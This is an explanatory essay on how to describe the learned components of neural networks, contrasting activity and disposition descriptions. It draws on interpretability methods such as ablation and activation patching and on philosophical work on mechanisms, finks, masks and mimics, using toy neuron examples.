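# Activities and dispositions: how to describe the learned components of neural networks

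## Networks, their parts, and two ways to describe a part

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts. An automatic procedure, not an engineer, sets the numbers inside the network, and researchers work out afterwards what each part contributes and how to describe it. Sometimes they describe what a part does on a particular occasion, such as copying a name to the output, which philosophers of science call an activity. At other times they attribute a disposition to the part, meaning a standing property of producing a certain effect if a certain condition holds, whether or not it ever does. Salt in a dry jar, for example, is soluble even if it never touches water. The difference matters in practice because researchers test a network on a limited set of inputs, while the people who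 rely on it also want to know about inputs that nobody has tried.

### Weights, activations and training

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, which may encode a sentence or a picture, and puts it through a chain of simple computations called layers. Each layer works on the results of the layers before it. Many layers are made of neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common function is ReLU, written max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. If the function's graph were a straight line, each output of the network would be just a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant, however many layers it had.

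The multipliers and biases are the network's weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same from one input to the next. An activation is a value the network computes while processing a particular input. Changing one word of a prompt changes many activations but no weights.

Training usually starts from random weights. The designers supply examples and a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the output they want. The standard method, gradient descent, calculates how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose a network has a single weight w, outputs w times its input, and should output 3 for the input 1. At w = 2 the loss, here the squared error, is 1, and its slope with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 3) = −2. With a step size of 0.1, w increases to 2.2 and the loss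 falls to 0.64. More steps bring w close to 3.

The same routine trains a language model, adjusting billions of weights at once, mostly on the task of predicting the next piece of a text. The procedure doesn't specify what any single weight is for. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

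### The parts of a transformer

Most research of this kind now concerns the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. Its output is a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities for the next token, so a component that raises the logit of "Paris" makes "Paris" more likely to come next, other things being equal.

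Between the two ends, each position in the text has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds its result back in. If h is the stream before a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the layer performs two additions:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

The stream at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made this sum the starting point for analysing transformers because it lets researchers separate one component's contribution from the others. They describe layers as "reading" from the stream and "writing" to it. A layer reads by multiplying the stream's vector by its input weights, and writes by multiplying its result by its output weights and adding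 the product to the stream. Later layers respond non-linearly to the whole stream, so the effects of two contributions on the final output need not add up, even though the contributions themselves do.

The attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and carry information from one position in the text to another. For each position, a head computes shares that sum to one, spread over that position and the earlier ones. It then averages vectors from those positions, weighted by the shares, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that some weight matrices determine where a head takes information from, while others determine what it takes and how it adds it to the stream, so the two operations are separable. The shares are activations, which the head computes anew for each prompt from fixed weights.

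The MLP ("multilayer perceptron") is a layer of neurons that applies the same computation at each position separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron's input weights determine how strongly a given stream activates it, and its output weights determine the direction in which it changes the stream when active.

Neurons and heads are built into the architecture. Researchers also work with parts they find by analysis, such as features (usually directions in the space of activations) and circuits (subgraphs of the computation that carry out a task). A "component" is any part, built in or found, that has a role in an explanation.

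### Ablation and activation patching

A component that is active whenever a network answers correctly may still have no effect on the answer. Researchers test for an effect by intervening on the component. In an ablation, they remove the component's output during a run and measure how the network's output changes.

Removing a component requires choosing what to put in its place. One option is zero, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that the zero point is arbitrary and that zeroing can push a model well outside its usual range of activations. Mean ablation inserts the component's average over some set of inputs, and resample ablation inserts its value from a different input. Both keep the model closer to normal operation than zeroing does, but mean ablation leaves in place whatever the component contributes equally on every input in the set.

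Activation patching is more targeted. Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* gives an example with three runs. First, the model processes "The capital of France is", and the experimenter saves its activations. Next, the model processes the same sentence with "Germany" in place of "France" and predicts "Berlin". Finally, the model processes the Germany sentence again, but the experimenter overwrites one component's activation with the value saved from the France run. If "Paris" becomes much more likely, that component carried information that affected the answer.

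Patching can also go in the other direction, from a run that lacks the behaviour into one that shows it, and this may give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why with a toy circuit. Suppose component C produces the behaviour only if A and B are both intact. If both are broken, restoring A alone does not bring the behaviour back, but if both are intact, breaking A alone removes it. If C instead needs only one of the two, restoring A is enough to bring the behaviour back, and breaking A alone does not remove it because B is still intact. The effect of patching A alone therefore depends on the state of B.

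Results also depend on the experimenter's choices. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the measure of performance and the reference set of inputs as choices that change results and that papers often leave unstated. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching supports no claims about a model's behaviour outside the set of prompts the experimenter sampled from.

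### What counts as "mechanistic"

Elhage and colleagues compared the field's goal to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The comparison is still used, but the word "mechanistic" now also describes much work that doesn't fit it. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" to the researcher Chris Olah, who wanted to distinguish his group's work on circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels an image classifier is most sensitive to. They distinguish four current uses. In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it discovers causal mechanisms inside the network that explain how inputs become outputs. In the broad technical sense, any study of a model's internals is mechanistic. The other two uses are social. One covers work from a particular community of researchers, many of whom came to the subject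 through AI safety, and the other covers interpretability research in general.

The technical boundary is blurred in practice. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input, such as whether a noun is plural, from a network's activations. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) observes that probing is much older than the label "mechanistic" but is now often described that way. A probe alone does not meet both of the criteria that Barez and colleagues set, which are engagement with a model's internals and causal claims that rest on interventions. It shows that information is present in the activations, but researchers must alter what the probe has found to show that the network uses it.

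Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give a stricter definition in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They require explanations to be model-level (about the network itself), ontic (referring to real entities within it), causal-mechanistic (tracing each step of a continuous causal chain) and falsifiable (yielding predictions that could fail). Some researchers go further and ask for the entire causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this requirement would exclude most of the field's early work.

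None of these definitions settles how to describe a part once someone has identified it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reports that the field still has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a working rule. It says that a description of a component's role can give what causes the component to activate or what happens downstream once it has, and preferably gives both. The rule leaves open whether to state each of these for a single run or for every possible input.

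### One neuron, described twice

A neuron small enough to work through by hand makes the choice concrete. It receives two numbers, x1 and x2, and computes

a = max(0, 2x1 + x2 − 2)

It then adds 3a to the output. The weights are 2 and 1 on the input side and 3 on the output side, and the bias is −2. The activation is a. On three inputs the neuron does the following:

| Input (x1, x2) | 2x1 + x2 − 2 | Activation a | Added to the output |
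|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 6 |

This is a description by activities. It lists what happened on each run, and an experimenter could compile it without looking at the weights.

The other description covers any input and attributes a disposition to the neuron. If 2x1 + x2 is greater than 2, the neuron adds three times the excess to the output; otherwise it adds nothing. Above the threshold, one more unit of x1 adds 6 to the output and one more unit of x2 adds 3. These statements hold for inputs such as (0, 4), where the neuron would add 6, even if the network never receives such an input.

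The formula and an input determine the corresponding row of the table, but the formula can't be recovered from the table alone. A different neuron, with activation max(0, x1) and the same output weight of 3, produces the same three rows, although its activation does not depend on x2. The two neurons give different outputs on other inputs. On (1, 0), the original neuron adds 0 and the second adds 3. On (0, 4), the original adds 6 and the second adds 0.

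Intervening on the activation does not distinguish the two neurons if only the three original inputs are used. Zero ablation lowers the output by 3, 0 and 6 for both neurons. Mean ablation replaces a with its average over the three runs, which is 1, so it changes nothing on (1, 1), even though each neuron contributes 3 to the output there. Patching the activation from (2, 0) into the run on (1, 1) raises the contribution from 3 to 6 for both neurons. Patching the inputs one at a time does distinguish the neurons, because it can create a new input. Taking x1 from the first run and x2 from the third, for example, gives (1, 0).

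The formula alone also does not explain why the output rose by 3 on a particular run. That explanation must include the input, (1, 1), and the resulting value of a, which was 1. Inside a full network, x1 and x2 would be activations of earlier components, and the earlier weights might never produce (0, 4) for any text a user could type. The formula would still be true of (0, 4), but it is less clear that this would help explain anything the network does. This leaves open whether an explanation of the network needs the record of what the neuron does, the rule for what it would do, or both.

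## Mechanisms, activities and the level where description stops

Since the 1990s, philosophers known as the new mechanists have tried to define what it means to explain something by its parts. They were reacting against the view that explaining an event means deriving it from laws of nature. Biologists, whose work they studied most closely, rarely do that and instead describe mechanisms, such as the one by which cells make proteins. The new mechanists disagree about what a mechanism contains besides its parts, and this disagreement bears on whether to describe a network's components by what they do or by the rules they follow.

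### Entities, activities and organisation

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". The changes lead from set-up conditions, the state in which the mechanism starts, to termination conditions, the end state that interests the scientist. Entities are things, such as molecules, and activities are what those things do, such as binding or repelling. Scientists usually name activities with verbs. The three philosophers include both because they think neither can replace the other. They write that pneumonia disappears because of what the penicillin does, not because of the penicillin itself.

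Their main example is a protein channel in the membrane of a nerve cell. A change of voltage spreads along the cell and repels positive charges in a coiled part of the protein. The coil rotates and a pore opens. Hairpin-shaped parts of the protein then move into the pore, and their charges make the pore selective for sodium. Sodium ions flow in and raise the voltage inside the cell. Each step pairs an entity with an activity. If a scientist draws an arrow between two stages but cannot name the activity it represents, the explanation has a gap. By this standard, the claim "this attention head affects the output" is incomplete until someone can replace "affects" with a more specific verb, such as "copies".

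Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005), in *Explanation*, define a mechanism as "a structure performing a function in virtue of its component parts", the operations of those parts and their organisation. They prefer "operation" to "activity" because "operation" draws attention to the parts involved, typically one that acts and one that changes. When the heart pumps, for example, its chambers contract and the blood moves. They also worry that describing mechanisms in terms of set-up and termination makes them seem to run in a straight line, when many respond continuously to a larger system around them. A transformer's computation for one token does run in a line, from the first layer to the last, but when the model writes a longer text, each token it produces becomes part of its next input.

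Stuart Glennan's definitions of a mechanism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) lists alongside others, emphasise interaction between parts. In 1996 he required parts to interact according to "direct causal laws". By 2002 he had replaced these laws with generalisations that relate a change in one part to a change in another and still hold when someone intervenes.

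The difference shows in the neuron that computes a = max(0, 2x1 + x2 − 2) and adds 3a to the output. Machamer and colleagues' definition requires an activity, such as adding 3 to the output on a run where a = 1, while Glennan's 2002 definition requires a rule, such as that above the threshold each further unit of x1 adds 6. Machamer and colleagues also require a mechanism to work in the same way under the same conditions, at least for the most part, so a record of one run would not satisfy either definition. Glennan's "minimal" definition of 2017, now widely used, drops that requirement and requires only parts whose activities and interactions are "organized so as to be responsible for the phenomenon". Under it, a chain of events behind a single odd answer counts as a mechanism even if the answer never recurs.

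All of these definitions except Glennan's first two mention organisation, which separates a mechanism from an aggregate. The weight of a heap of sand is the sum of the weights of its grains, however they are arranged, whereas a mechanism's behaviour depends on how its parts are arranged. If a network applies ReLU to 2 and to −1 and then adds the results, it gets 2. If it adds first and then applies ReLU, it gets 1, even though the inputs and the kinds of operation are the same. Some rearrangements leave a network's output unchanged. For example, two neurons in the same layer can swap places if their weights move with them, because every connection stays as it was.

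### How a part comes to belong to a mechanism

The paint on a car is part of the car but not of the mechanism that moves it. Constitutive relevance is the philosophical term for the relation between a working part and the behaviour it helps to explain. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver proposed a test for it called mutual manipulability. A part is relevant if an experimenter can change the behaviour of the whole by changing what the part does, and can also change what the part does by changing the behaviour of the whole. If neither manipulation works, the part is irrelevant.

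Suppose the behaviour to explain is the rise in the output from 0 to 3 when the neuron's input changes from (0, 1) to (1, 1), and nothing else contributes to the output. In the top-down experiment, the researcher changes the input and sees a rise from 0 to 1. In the bottom-up experiments, the researcher leaves the input alone and changes a. Setting a to 0 on (1, 1) lowers the output from 3 to 0, and setting a to 1 on (0, 1) raises it from 0 to 3. The neuron passes. Small changes to the set-up produce less tidy results:

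| Component | Changing the input changes it | Lowering it changes the output | Raising it changes the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neuron, on (0, 1) and (1, 1) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The neuron, on (0, 0) and (0, 1) only | No | No | Yes |
| An extra neuron with activation max(0, x1) and output weight 0 | Yes | No | No |
| One of two copies of the neuron, with the total output capped at 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
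| The neuron's bias of −2 | No | Yes | Yes |

The extra neuron resembles one of Craver's cases. Blood flow in the brain rises while a person performs a mental task, but preventing the rise does not stop the person from performing it. Craver excluded blood flow on that ground alone, although his stated condition for irrelevance also requires that changing the person's performance leave blood flow unchanged. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, document this and other inconsistencies in how he used the test.

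The neuron is inactive on both (0, 0) and (0, 1), although activating it would raise the output. Craver's two conditions leave open whether it plays a role, whereas a researcher who relied on ablation alone would conclude that it plays none.

A deeper problem with the test is that manipulating the behaviour of the whole can't be an "ideal intervention", as Craver wanted each manipulation to be. An ideal intervention affects the thing measured only through the thing manipulated. But the behaviour of a whole consists of what its parts do, so nobody can change it without directly changing some part as well. Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, concluded that many of the relations in question are causal after all. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, rebuilt the account along these lines, treating the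 behaviour of the whole as a relation between an input and an output. They count a part as constitutively relevant if it lies causally between the two.

Their new test requires positive results in all three columns of the table, and the part's activity in each experiment must be of the same kind and in an overlapping range. The neuron passes the test on (0, 1) and (1, 1), since the active value of a is 1 throughout. The other four rows remain undecided, because Craver and colleagues offer the test as a sufficient condition for relevance, not a necessary one. They give two examples of relevant parts that fail it. Removing one of a person's two kidneys has no effect on the concentration of the blood because the other compensates, much as with the copied neuron. The bottom bracket of a bicycle, which holds the spindle between the pedals in place, is necessary for riding, but pedalling does not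 change it.

Baumgartner and Casini object that if a test can never show a part to be irrelevant, it cannot be used to distinguish a good explanation from one that includes irrelevant parts. They also deny that the bracket is a causal link between pedalling and moving, since pedalling has no effect on it. If stable conditions count as constituents anyway, then gravity and a moderate temperature count too.

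In networks, this objection applies to every weight and bias. Changing one can change the output, but inputs do not change weights or biases during a run. If such stable conditions count as part of the mechanism, it is hard to see why the chip's power supply would not. Machamer and colleagues' treatment of set-up conditions suggests an answer. They regard the shape and charges of the channel protein as part of the mechanism, although these are not inputs to it, because they determine what the protein can do next. Weights fit that description because they are properties that make a neuron or head act as it does, and they need not be acting parts themselves.

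Baumgartner and Casini also construct a system that passes all three experiments even though the input never influences the output through the part. The system has three background settings. The input can change the part only in the first, and the part can change the output only in the other two, so running the experiments in different settings misleads the experimenter. An existing causal test avoids this error by keeping the background fixed, blocking the other routes, and checking whether the input still changes the output. In a language model, the background includes the rest of the prompt. Showing that the input affects a head on one set of prompts, and that the head affects the output on another, therefore does not establish that the head carries anything from the input to the output.

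### Constitution or causation

Philosophers still disagree about whether constitutive relevance is a distinct relation. Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, argues that the 2021 account removes the older account's incoherence by reducing constitution to causal mediation, in which one thing affects another through a third. She finds that classic experiments on action potentials, the electrical pulses of nerve cells, establish mediation without requiring a second relation. She thinks mechanistic explanation survives this reduction because its strength comes from careful study of causes at many scales.

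Baumgartner and Casini want to keep constitution distinct from causation. On their theory, a constituent belongs to a minimal set of parts such that any intervention that changes the behaviour of the whole also changes at least one part in the set. This excludes the bicycle bracket. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, a post on the Brains blog, replies that a whole and its parts are not fully distinct, so they cannot lie on separate causal paths as the theory requires.

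For a single neuron or head, the outcome matters little because activation patching already tests for mediation, and its results stand whichever side is right. The distinction matters more when researchers compare a component with something that contains it. Craver and Bechtel (2007) hold that causation occurs only within a level, and that the relation between levels is constitution. Suppose that the example neuron is the only active neuron in its layer and adds 3 to the output. Ablating either the neuron or the layer removes 3. Someone who treated the two as separate causes and added their effects would get 6, twice the actual contribution.

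### Bottoming out

The parts of a mechanism often contain mechanisms of their own. Machamer and colleagues observe that scientists' descriptions nevertheless "bottom out", meaning that they stop at components the scientists regard as "relatively fundamental" or unproblematic for their purposes. Molecular biologists stop at molecules and ions and rarely go on to quantum physics, although some problem might one day require it. Neurobiologists interested in how animals behave may stop at a much higher level.

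Machamer and colleagues did not write about artificial networks, but their point carries over to a transformer, which has several candidates for a lowest level:

| Lowest level | A question it answers | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware operations | Why do two chips give slightly different logits for the same prompt? | Why does the model prefer "Paris" to "Berlin"? |
| Single weights | Which numbers did a further round of training change? | What does one of these numbers contribute to the answer? |
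| Neurons | Which inputs make this unit change the stream, and in which direction? | How did information arrive from an earlier word? |
| Attention heads | Which earlier word did the information come from? | Which property of that word does it concern? |
| Features | Which property of the text do the activations encode at this point? | Which computation produced that encoding? |

An engineer tracing a rounding error has good reason to examine the hardware. The same detail doesn't help explain why a model prefers "Paris", because the model would normally prefer "Paris" on a different chip too. Single weights are also too low a level of description, because a weight's effect depends on other parameters. The example neuron's weight of 2 on x1 affects the output for (1, 1) because the bias is −2. With a bias of −200, the same weight would have no effect on the output for that input.

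The candidate components also do not all fit into a single hierarchy of levels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one component is at a lower mechanistic level than another only if it is a working part of the other, regardless of size. A weight is part of a neuron in this sense. But a feature may be spread over many neurons, each of which also contributes to other features, so neither the feature nor the neuron is simply a part of the other. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, names neurons, layers, circuits and activation patterns as possible components of a mechanistic explanation, a list that includes both things engineers build in and patterns that exist only while a network is processing something.

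Networks also challenge the idea that explanations become intelligible when they reach a field's accepted lowest level. Researchers with access to a model can record every multiplication and addition it performs. Each step is easy to understand, but a complete record of billions of them would still leave most readers unable to say why the model answered as it did. Machamer and colleagues partly allow for this, since they hold that higher levels are as necessary for understanding as lower ones. They also separate intelligibility from truth. In the 1950s James Watson proposed that amino acids line up by fitting into differently shaped holes in RNA. It was easy to follow and consistent with the evidence of the time, but it was wrong. An explanation of a network in terms of a few clearly labelled features could be wrong in the same way.

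### Function, file and run

The word "network" can refer to a mathematical function, a stored file or a running process, and only the running process clearly has activities.

A function in this sense is a pairing of inputs with outputs. The neuron's function pairs (1, 1) with 3 whether or not anyone builds the neuron. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy excludes mathematical relations from mechanisms because they do not depend on what causes what in the world. The function also does not determine the neuron's activation. A neuron with input weights of 6 and 3, a bias of −6 and an output weight of 1 computes the same function, but its activation on (1, 1) is 3 instead of 1.

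A file is a physical pattern on a storage device. The file for the example neuron contains the numbers 2, 1, −2 and 3, but it does not multiply anything. A computer may copy or compress the file, but copying and compressing are not activities of the neuron.

When a network runs, hardware multiplies and adds, and activations take on values at particular times. Machamer and colleagues discuss a similar case, an algorithm that represents protein synthesis. They say that once someone writes it as a program and a machine runs it, it becomes "an actual mechanism of a very different kind". The components of a running network are less localized than those of a cell, since an attention head has no fixed place on a chip and the same circuits may do the arithmetic for many heads in turn. The new mechanists accept components that are spread out in this way. Heads also meet a stricter condition that Glennan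 set in 1996, that one should in principle be able to take a part out and study it elsewhere, because a researcher can copy a head's matrices and apply them to any vectors of the right size.

### The network that never runs

The hard case is a network that nobody runs after training. The network runs many times during training, but the last step changes its weights once more, so if its owners delete the finished file before running it, the final weights never process an input.

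On the definitions above, a stored network contains no mechanism, because it has no activities and there is no phenomenon for them to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that machines can be on or off, whereas a mechanism that involves a machine is that machine in action. A stored network is closer to a machine that is switched off. Hochstein's *Mechanistic Mayhem* describes the same contrast between machines and mechanisms, and says that on the new mechanists' view, mechanisms in nature are always in action.

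People can still make true and useful claims about the parts of a network that has not been run. For example, a researcher can read the weights in its file and work out that one neuron would add 6 to the output for the input (0, 4). Machamer and colleagues' term "mechanism schema" partly fits this case. It refers to an abstract description of a type of mechanism, which scientists can fill in and use for prediction. The researcher can use a schema to state what the network would do. But a schema is a description, and some difference between the files themselves makes it correct about this file and wrong about another.

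Suppose one file contains the example neuron, another contains the neuron with activation max(0, x1) that matched it on three inputs, and neither file has been run. The two neurons would respond differently to (0, 4), but a description limited to activities cannot distinguish them because neither has done anything yet. The difference lies in the stored numbers and the program that would read them, since a program that read the same numbers in another order would compute something else. The same problem arises in networks that run every day, for any neuron that no input has yet activated.

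## Dispositions and the tests that can mislead about them

Philosophers have argued since the 1920s about how to understand claims about what a thing would do, mostly with examples like soluble salt and fragile glass. Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to define scientific terms by what people can observe, proposed that a thing put into water is soluble if and only if it dissolves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) points out that this rule does not cover anything that stays dry. A rule of the same form for a network would cover only the inputs that someone has tried.

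### Stimulus, manifestation and basis

A precise description of a disposition specifies a stimulus condition, which triggers the disposition, and a manifestation, which is the effect that follows. Everyday words like "fragile" leave both vague. If a glass is fragile, it is unclear whether twisting it tests its fragility as striking it does, or whether a clean crack counts as breaking. "The disposition to break in response to being struck" is more definite. The neuron that computes a = max(0, 2x1 + x2 − 2) and adds 3a to the output has an equally definite disposition to add 6 in response to the input (0, 4).

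The basis of a disposition is the property or properties that, together with the stimulus, cause the manifestation. Some glasses are fragile because of their irregular atomic structure and others because of weak bonds between molecules. The basis of the neuron's disposition is its two input weights, its bias and its output weight. The neuron with input weights of 6 and 3 computes the same function but has a different basis. The philosopher David Armstrong identified a disposition with its basis, which implies that these two neurons have different dispositions. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson identified a disposition with the property of having some suitable basis or other, which the two neurons share.

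The obvious way to ascribe dispositions to untested things is to say what they would do if someone tested them. On the simple conditional analysis, a thing is disposed to do M in situation S if and only if it would do M if S held. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine accepted this analysis. It gives the right answer for the neuron and (0, 4), even if nobody ever runs the network.

### Finks, masks and mimics

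C. B. Martin published the first well-known counterexamples in 1994. He imagined an "electro-fink", a machine that makes a dead electrical wire live when a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would conduct if touched, but it is dead until then. A reversed electro-fink makes a live wire dead at the first touch, so the wire is live but would not conduct if touched. Schrenk (2010) concludes in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* that the conditional is neither sufficient nor necessary for the disposition.

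One objection is that the machine would have to act instantly, or some current would flow first. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) answers this by changing the manifestation to a current that is strong enough, and lasts long enough, to electrocute someone. The reverse machine can then be an ordinary circuit breaker that cuts off the current before it can electrocute anyone.

A mask blocks a disposition's manifestation without removing the disposition. Mark Johnston (1992) and Alexander Bird (1998), who called masks "antidotes", described such cases. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material would not break if struck, although the packing does not change the structure that makes the glass fragile. Similarly, a poison remains poisonous even if someone who swallows it then takes an antidote. Kroll (2017), in *Teleological Dispositions*, notes that the antidote can work after the poison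 has begun to do harm, by stopping further damage.

In the third kind of case, something else mimics the manifestation. Lewis describes a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. A man who hates styrofoam hears the sound, comes over and tears the dish apart. The dish would end up broken if struck, but it seems wrong to call it fragile.

Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis by denying that the wrapped glass is disposed to break when struck. They say it is disposed only to break when struck without its packing. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* argues that both defences fail. Lewis argues against such defences by imagining two identical glasses from one production line. A sorcerer watches over one of them and will make it unbreakable the instant anything strikes it. The other glass is fragile, and since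 the two have the same intrinsic properties (those a thing has regardless of its surroundings), Lewis concludes that the watched glass is fragile too.

In *The Material Mind*, Kistler adds "under normal circumstances" to the conditional. A fragile vase may survive a fall onto a hard floor mounted on springs, but that is not a normal floor, so the vase still counts as fragile. Critics reply that if "normal" rules out whatever would stop the vase from breaking, the analysis is trivial, because it amounts to the claim that the vase would break unless something stopped it from breaking.

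### Lewis's repair

Lewis keeps a conditional but makes it about the disposition's basis. In his analysis, a thing is disposed to M in S if and only if it has an intrinsic property B such that, if S held and the thing kept B for long enough, S and B would together cause it to M, and B would be the thing's entire contribution to the cause.

The live wire counts as disposed to conduct because it has free electrons or some similar property, and it would conduct if it kept that property when touched. This is why the definition requires the thing to keep B. The definition also requires B to be everything the thing itself contributes to the response. This rules out the dead wire, because whatever properties it has beforehand, it would conduct only with the help of a further property that the machine supplies.

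Lewis includes the word "intrinsic" because of cases like Willie, a weakling and pacifist with a very large and protective brother. Anyone who bothers Willie will get hurt, but Lewis attributes the dangerous disposition to the brother, whose own properties would cause the harm. Some dispositions are not intrinsic. Sydney Shoemaker observed that a key can lose its disposition to open his front door if someone changes the lock, and Jennifer McKitrick gives weight, visibility and vulnerability as further examples.

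Masks and mimics remain a problem. The wrapped glass would keep its structure when struck and still would not break. Lewis replies that the stimulus condition was too loosely stated, and that a poison, for instance, is a substance disposed to kill if swallowed *without its antidote*. He thinks such corrections concern the word "poison", not dispositions in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a tension in this reply. If the wrapped glass is disposed to break only when struck without packing, it differs in disposition from an identical unwrapped glass, but Lewis's argument about the sorcerer assumed that duplicates have the same dispositions.

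Schlosser, in *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, reformulates Lewis's account to handle masks. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman require only that the thing would M in a suitable proportion of the detailed situations in which S holds. A fragile glass meets this condition because most struck glasses are not wrapped. This resembles scoring a model on a sample of inputs, and it raises a similar difficulty, since someone has to decide which situations to count and how to weight them. Gebharter (2021), in *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions*, judges that no conditional account yet handles all the counterexamples satisfactorily.

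### The neuron with a neighbour

Adding a second neuron is enough to reconstruct these philosophers' cases in a neural network. Each case concerns the original neuron's disposition to bring the output to 3 when the input is (1, 1). Apart from the original neuron, only the added neuron contributes to the output.

For a fink, the added neuron sits in an earlier layer and has the activation k = max(0, 2x1 + x2 − 2). The original neuron now subtracts k before applying ReLU:

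a = max(0, 2x1 + x2 − 2 − k)

On (1, 1), k is 1, so the original neuron's sum falls from 1 to 0 and its output stays at 0. The input raises the neuron's threshold from 2 to 3, just enough to keep it inactive. The same wiring can also create a disposition. If the original neuron's bias were −200, it would be inactive on (1, 1) by itself, but an added neuron that contributed 198k to its sum would bring the sum to 1.

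For a mask, the added neuron is in the same layer as the original, with the same input weights and bias but an output weight of −3. The original neuron adds 3 to the output and the added neuron subtracts 3.

For a mimic, the original neuron's output weight is 0, so it adds nothing directly to the output. An added neuron in a later layer receives a and adds 3a to the output.

| Case | Output on (1, 1) | With the original neuron ablated | With the added neuron ablated |
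|---|---|---|---|
| Original neuron alone | 3 | 0 | No added neuron |
| Fink | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Mask | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| Mimic | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who only presents (1, 1) and reads the output would conclude that the original neuron lacks the disposition in the fink and mask cases. Zero ablation of the original neuron reveals the mask, because the output drops by 3, but does not reveal the fink. In the mimic case, ablation gives the same result as it would for a neuron that writes to the output directly. To expose the mimic, the researcher has to ablate the original neuron while holding the added neuron's activation at 1, which leaves the output at 3.

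With a slightly different mask, even ablating the original neuron fails to reveal its contribution. Suppose the added neuron's output weight is −6 and the final output passes through ReLU. On (1, 1), the contributions sum to −3, which ReLU turns into 0. Ablating the original neuron leaves −6, which also becomes 0. Ablating only the added neuron changes the output to 3.

Whether the added neuron is a fink depends on what counts as the basis of the original neuron's disposition. If the basis is the neuron's stored numbers, which stay fixed during a run, the added neuron only blocks the manifestation, so it is a mask. If the basis includes the neuron's threshold on a particular run, the added neuron removes part of the basis and is a fink. A fink that changed the stored numbers would need something outside the normal computation, such as software that swaps in different weights when it detects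 a certain input.

Whether an indirect effect manifests a disposition or only mimics it depends on the disposition. Lewis points out that HIV kills mostly by weakening the body's defences against other pathogens, yet people still call it lethal. "Lethal" therefore covers indirect effects, although "fragile" apparently does not. In a deep network, most components affect the output largely through later ones, so a definition that accepted only direct effects would exclude much of what researchers want to explain. A claim that a neuron "raises the output" therefore needs to specify whether effects through other components count.

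A description of a neuron's disposition also needs to specify the effect, because some of the neuron's dispositions are intrinsic and others are extrinsic, like that of Shoemaker's key. Whether the neuron's activation is 1, given the three numbers it receives in the fink case, depends only on its own weights and bias. Whether the neuron makes "Paris" a more likely answer depends on the layers after it, and further training of those layers could change this without altering the neuron.

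### Many manifestations and stable capacities

A single-track disposition has one pair of stimulus and manifestation, and a multi-track disposition has several. Most metaphysicians think multi-track dispositions exist, though E. J. Lowe denied it. Kistler gives the example of mass, which he takes from D. H. Mellor. A body's mass determines both how fast it accelerates under a given force and how strongly it attracts another body at a given distance.

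The example neuron's manifestations vary only in quantity, because each input changes how much the neuron adds to the same output. A component that copied names in one kind of text and closed brackets in another would have manifestations that vary in kind, as those of mass do. Observers can also mistake vague wording for several tracks. "Poisonous" sometimes means poisonous to humans and sometimes poisonous to dogs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the word then refers to two different dispositions, so arsenic does not gain a second track. Similarly, "responds to French text" might mean one thing when researchers test single words and another when they test whole documents.

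Nancy Cartwright's notion of a capacity is close to that of a multi-track disposition, such as electric charge. She regards capacities as real properties, and scientific laws as statements of which capacities there are and how they work together. She also makes the stronger claim that a thing carries its capacity from one setting to another and makes its characteristic contribution even when other causes hide the result. In the mask example, the original neuron still adds 3 even though the output stays at 0. A researcher who measures a component's contribution on one set of prompts and expects the same contribution on others is attributing a capacity in this sense. The simple conditional analysis does not support that expectation, because a conditional about one setting can be true while a similar one about another is false. The researcher needs evidence from more than one setting, because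 a component's contribution may change between settings.

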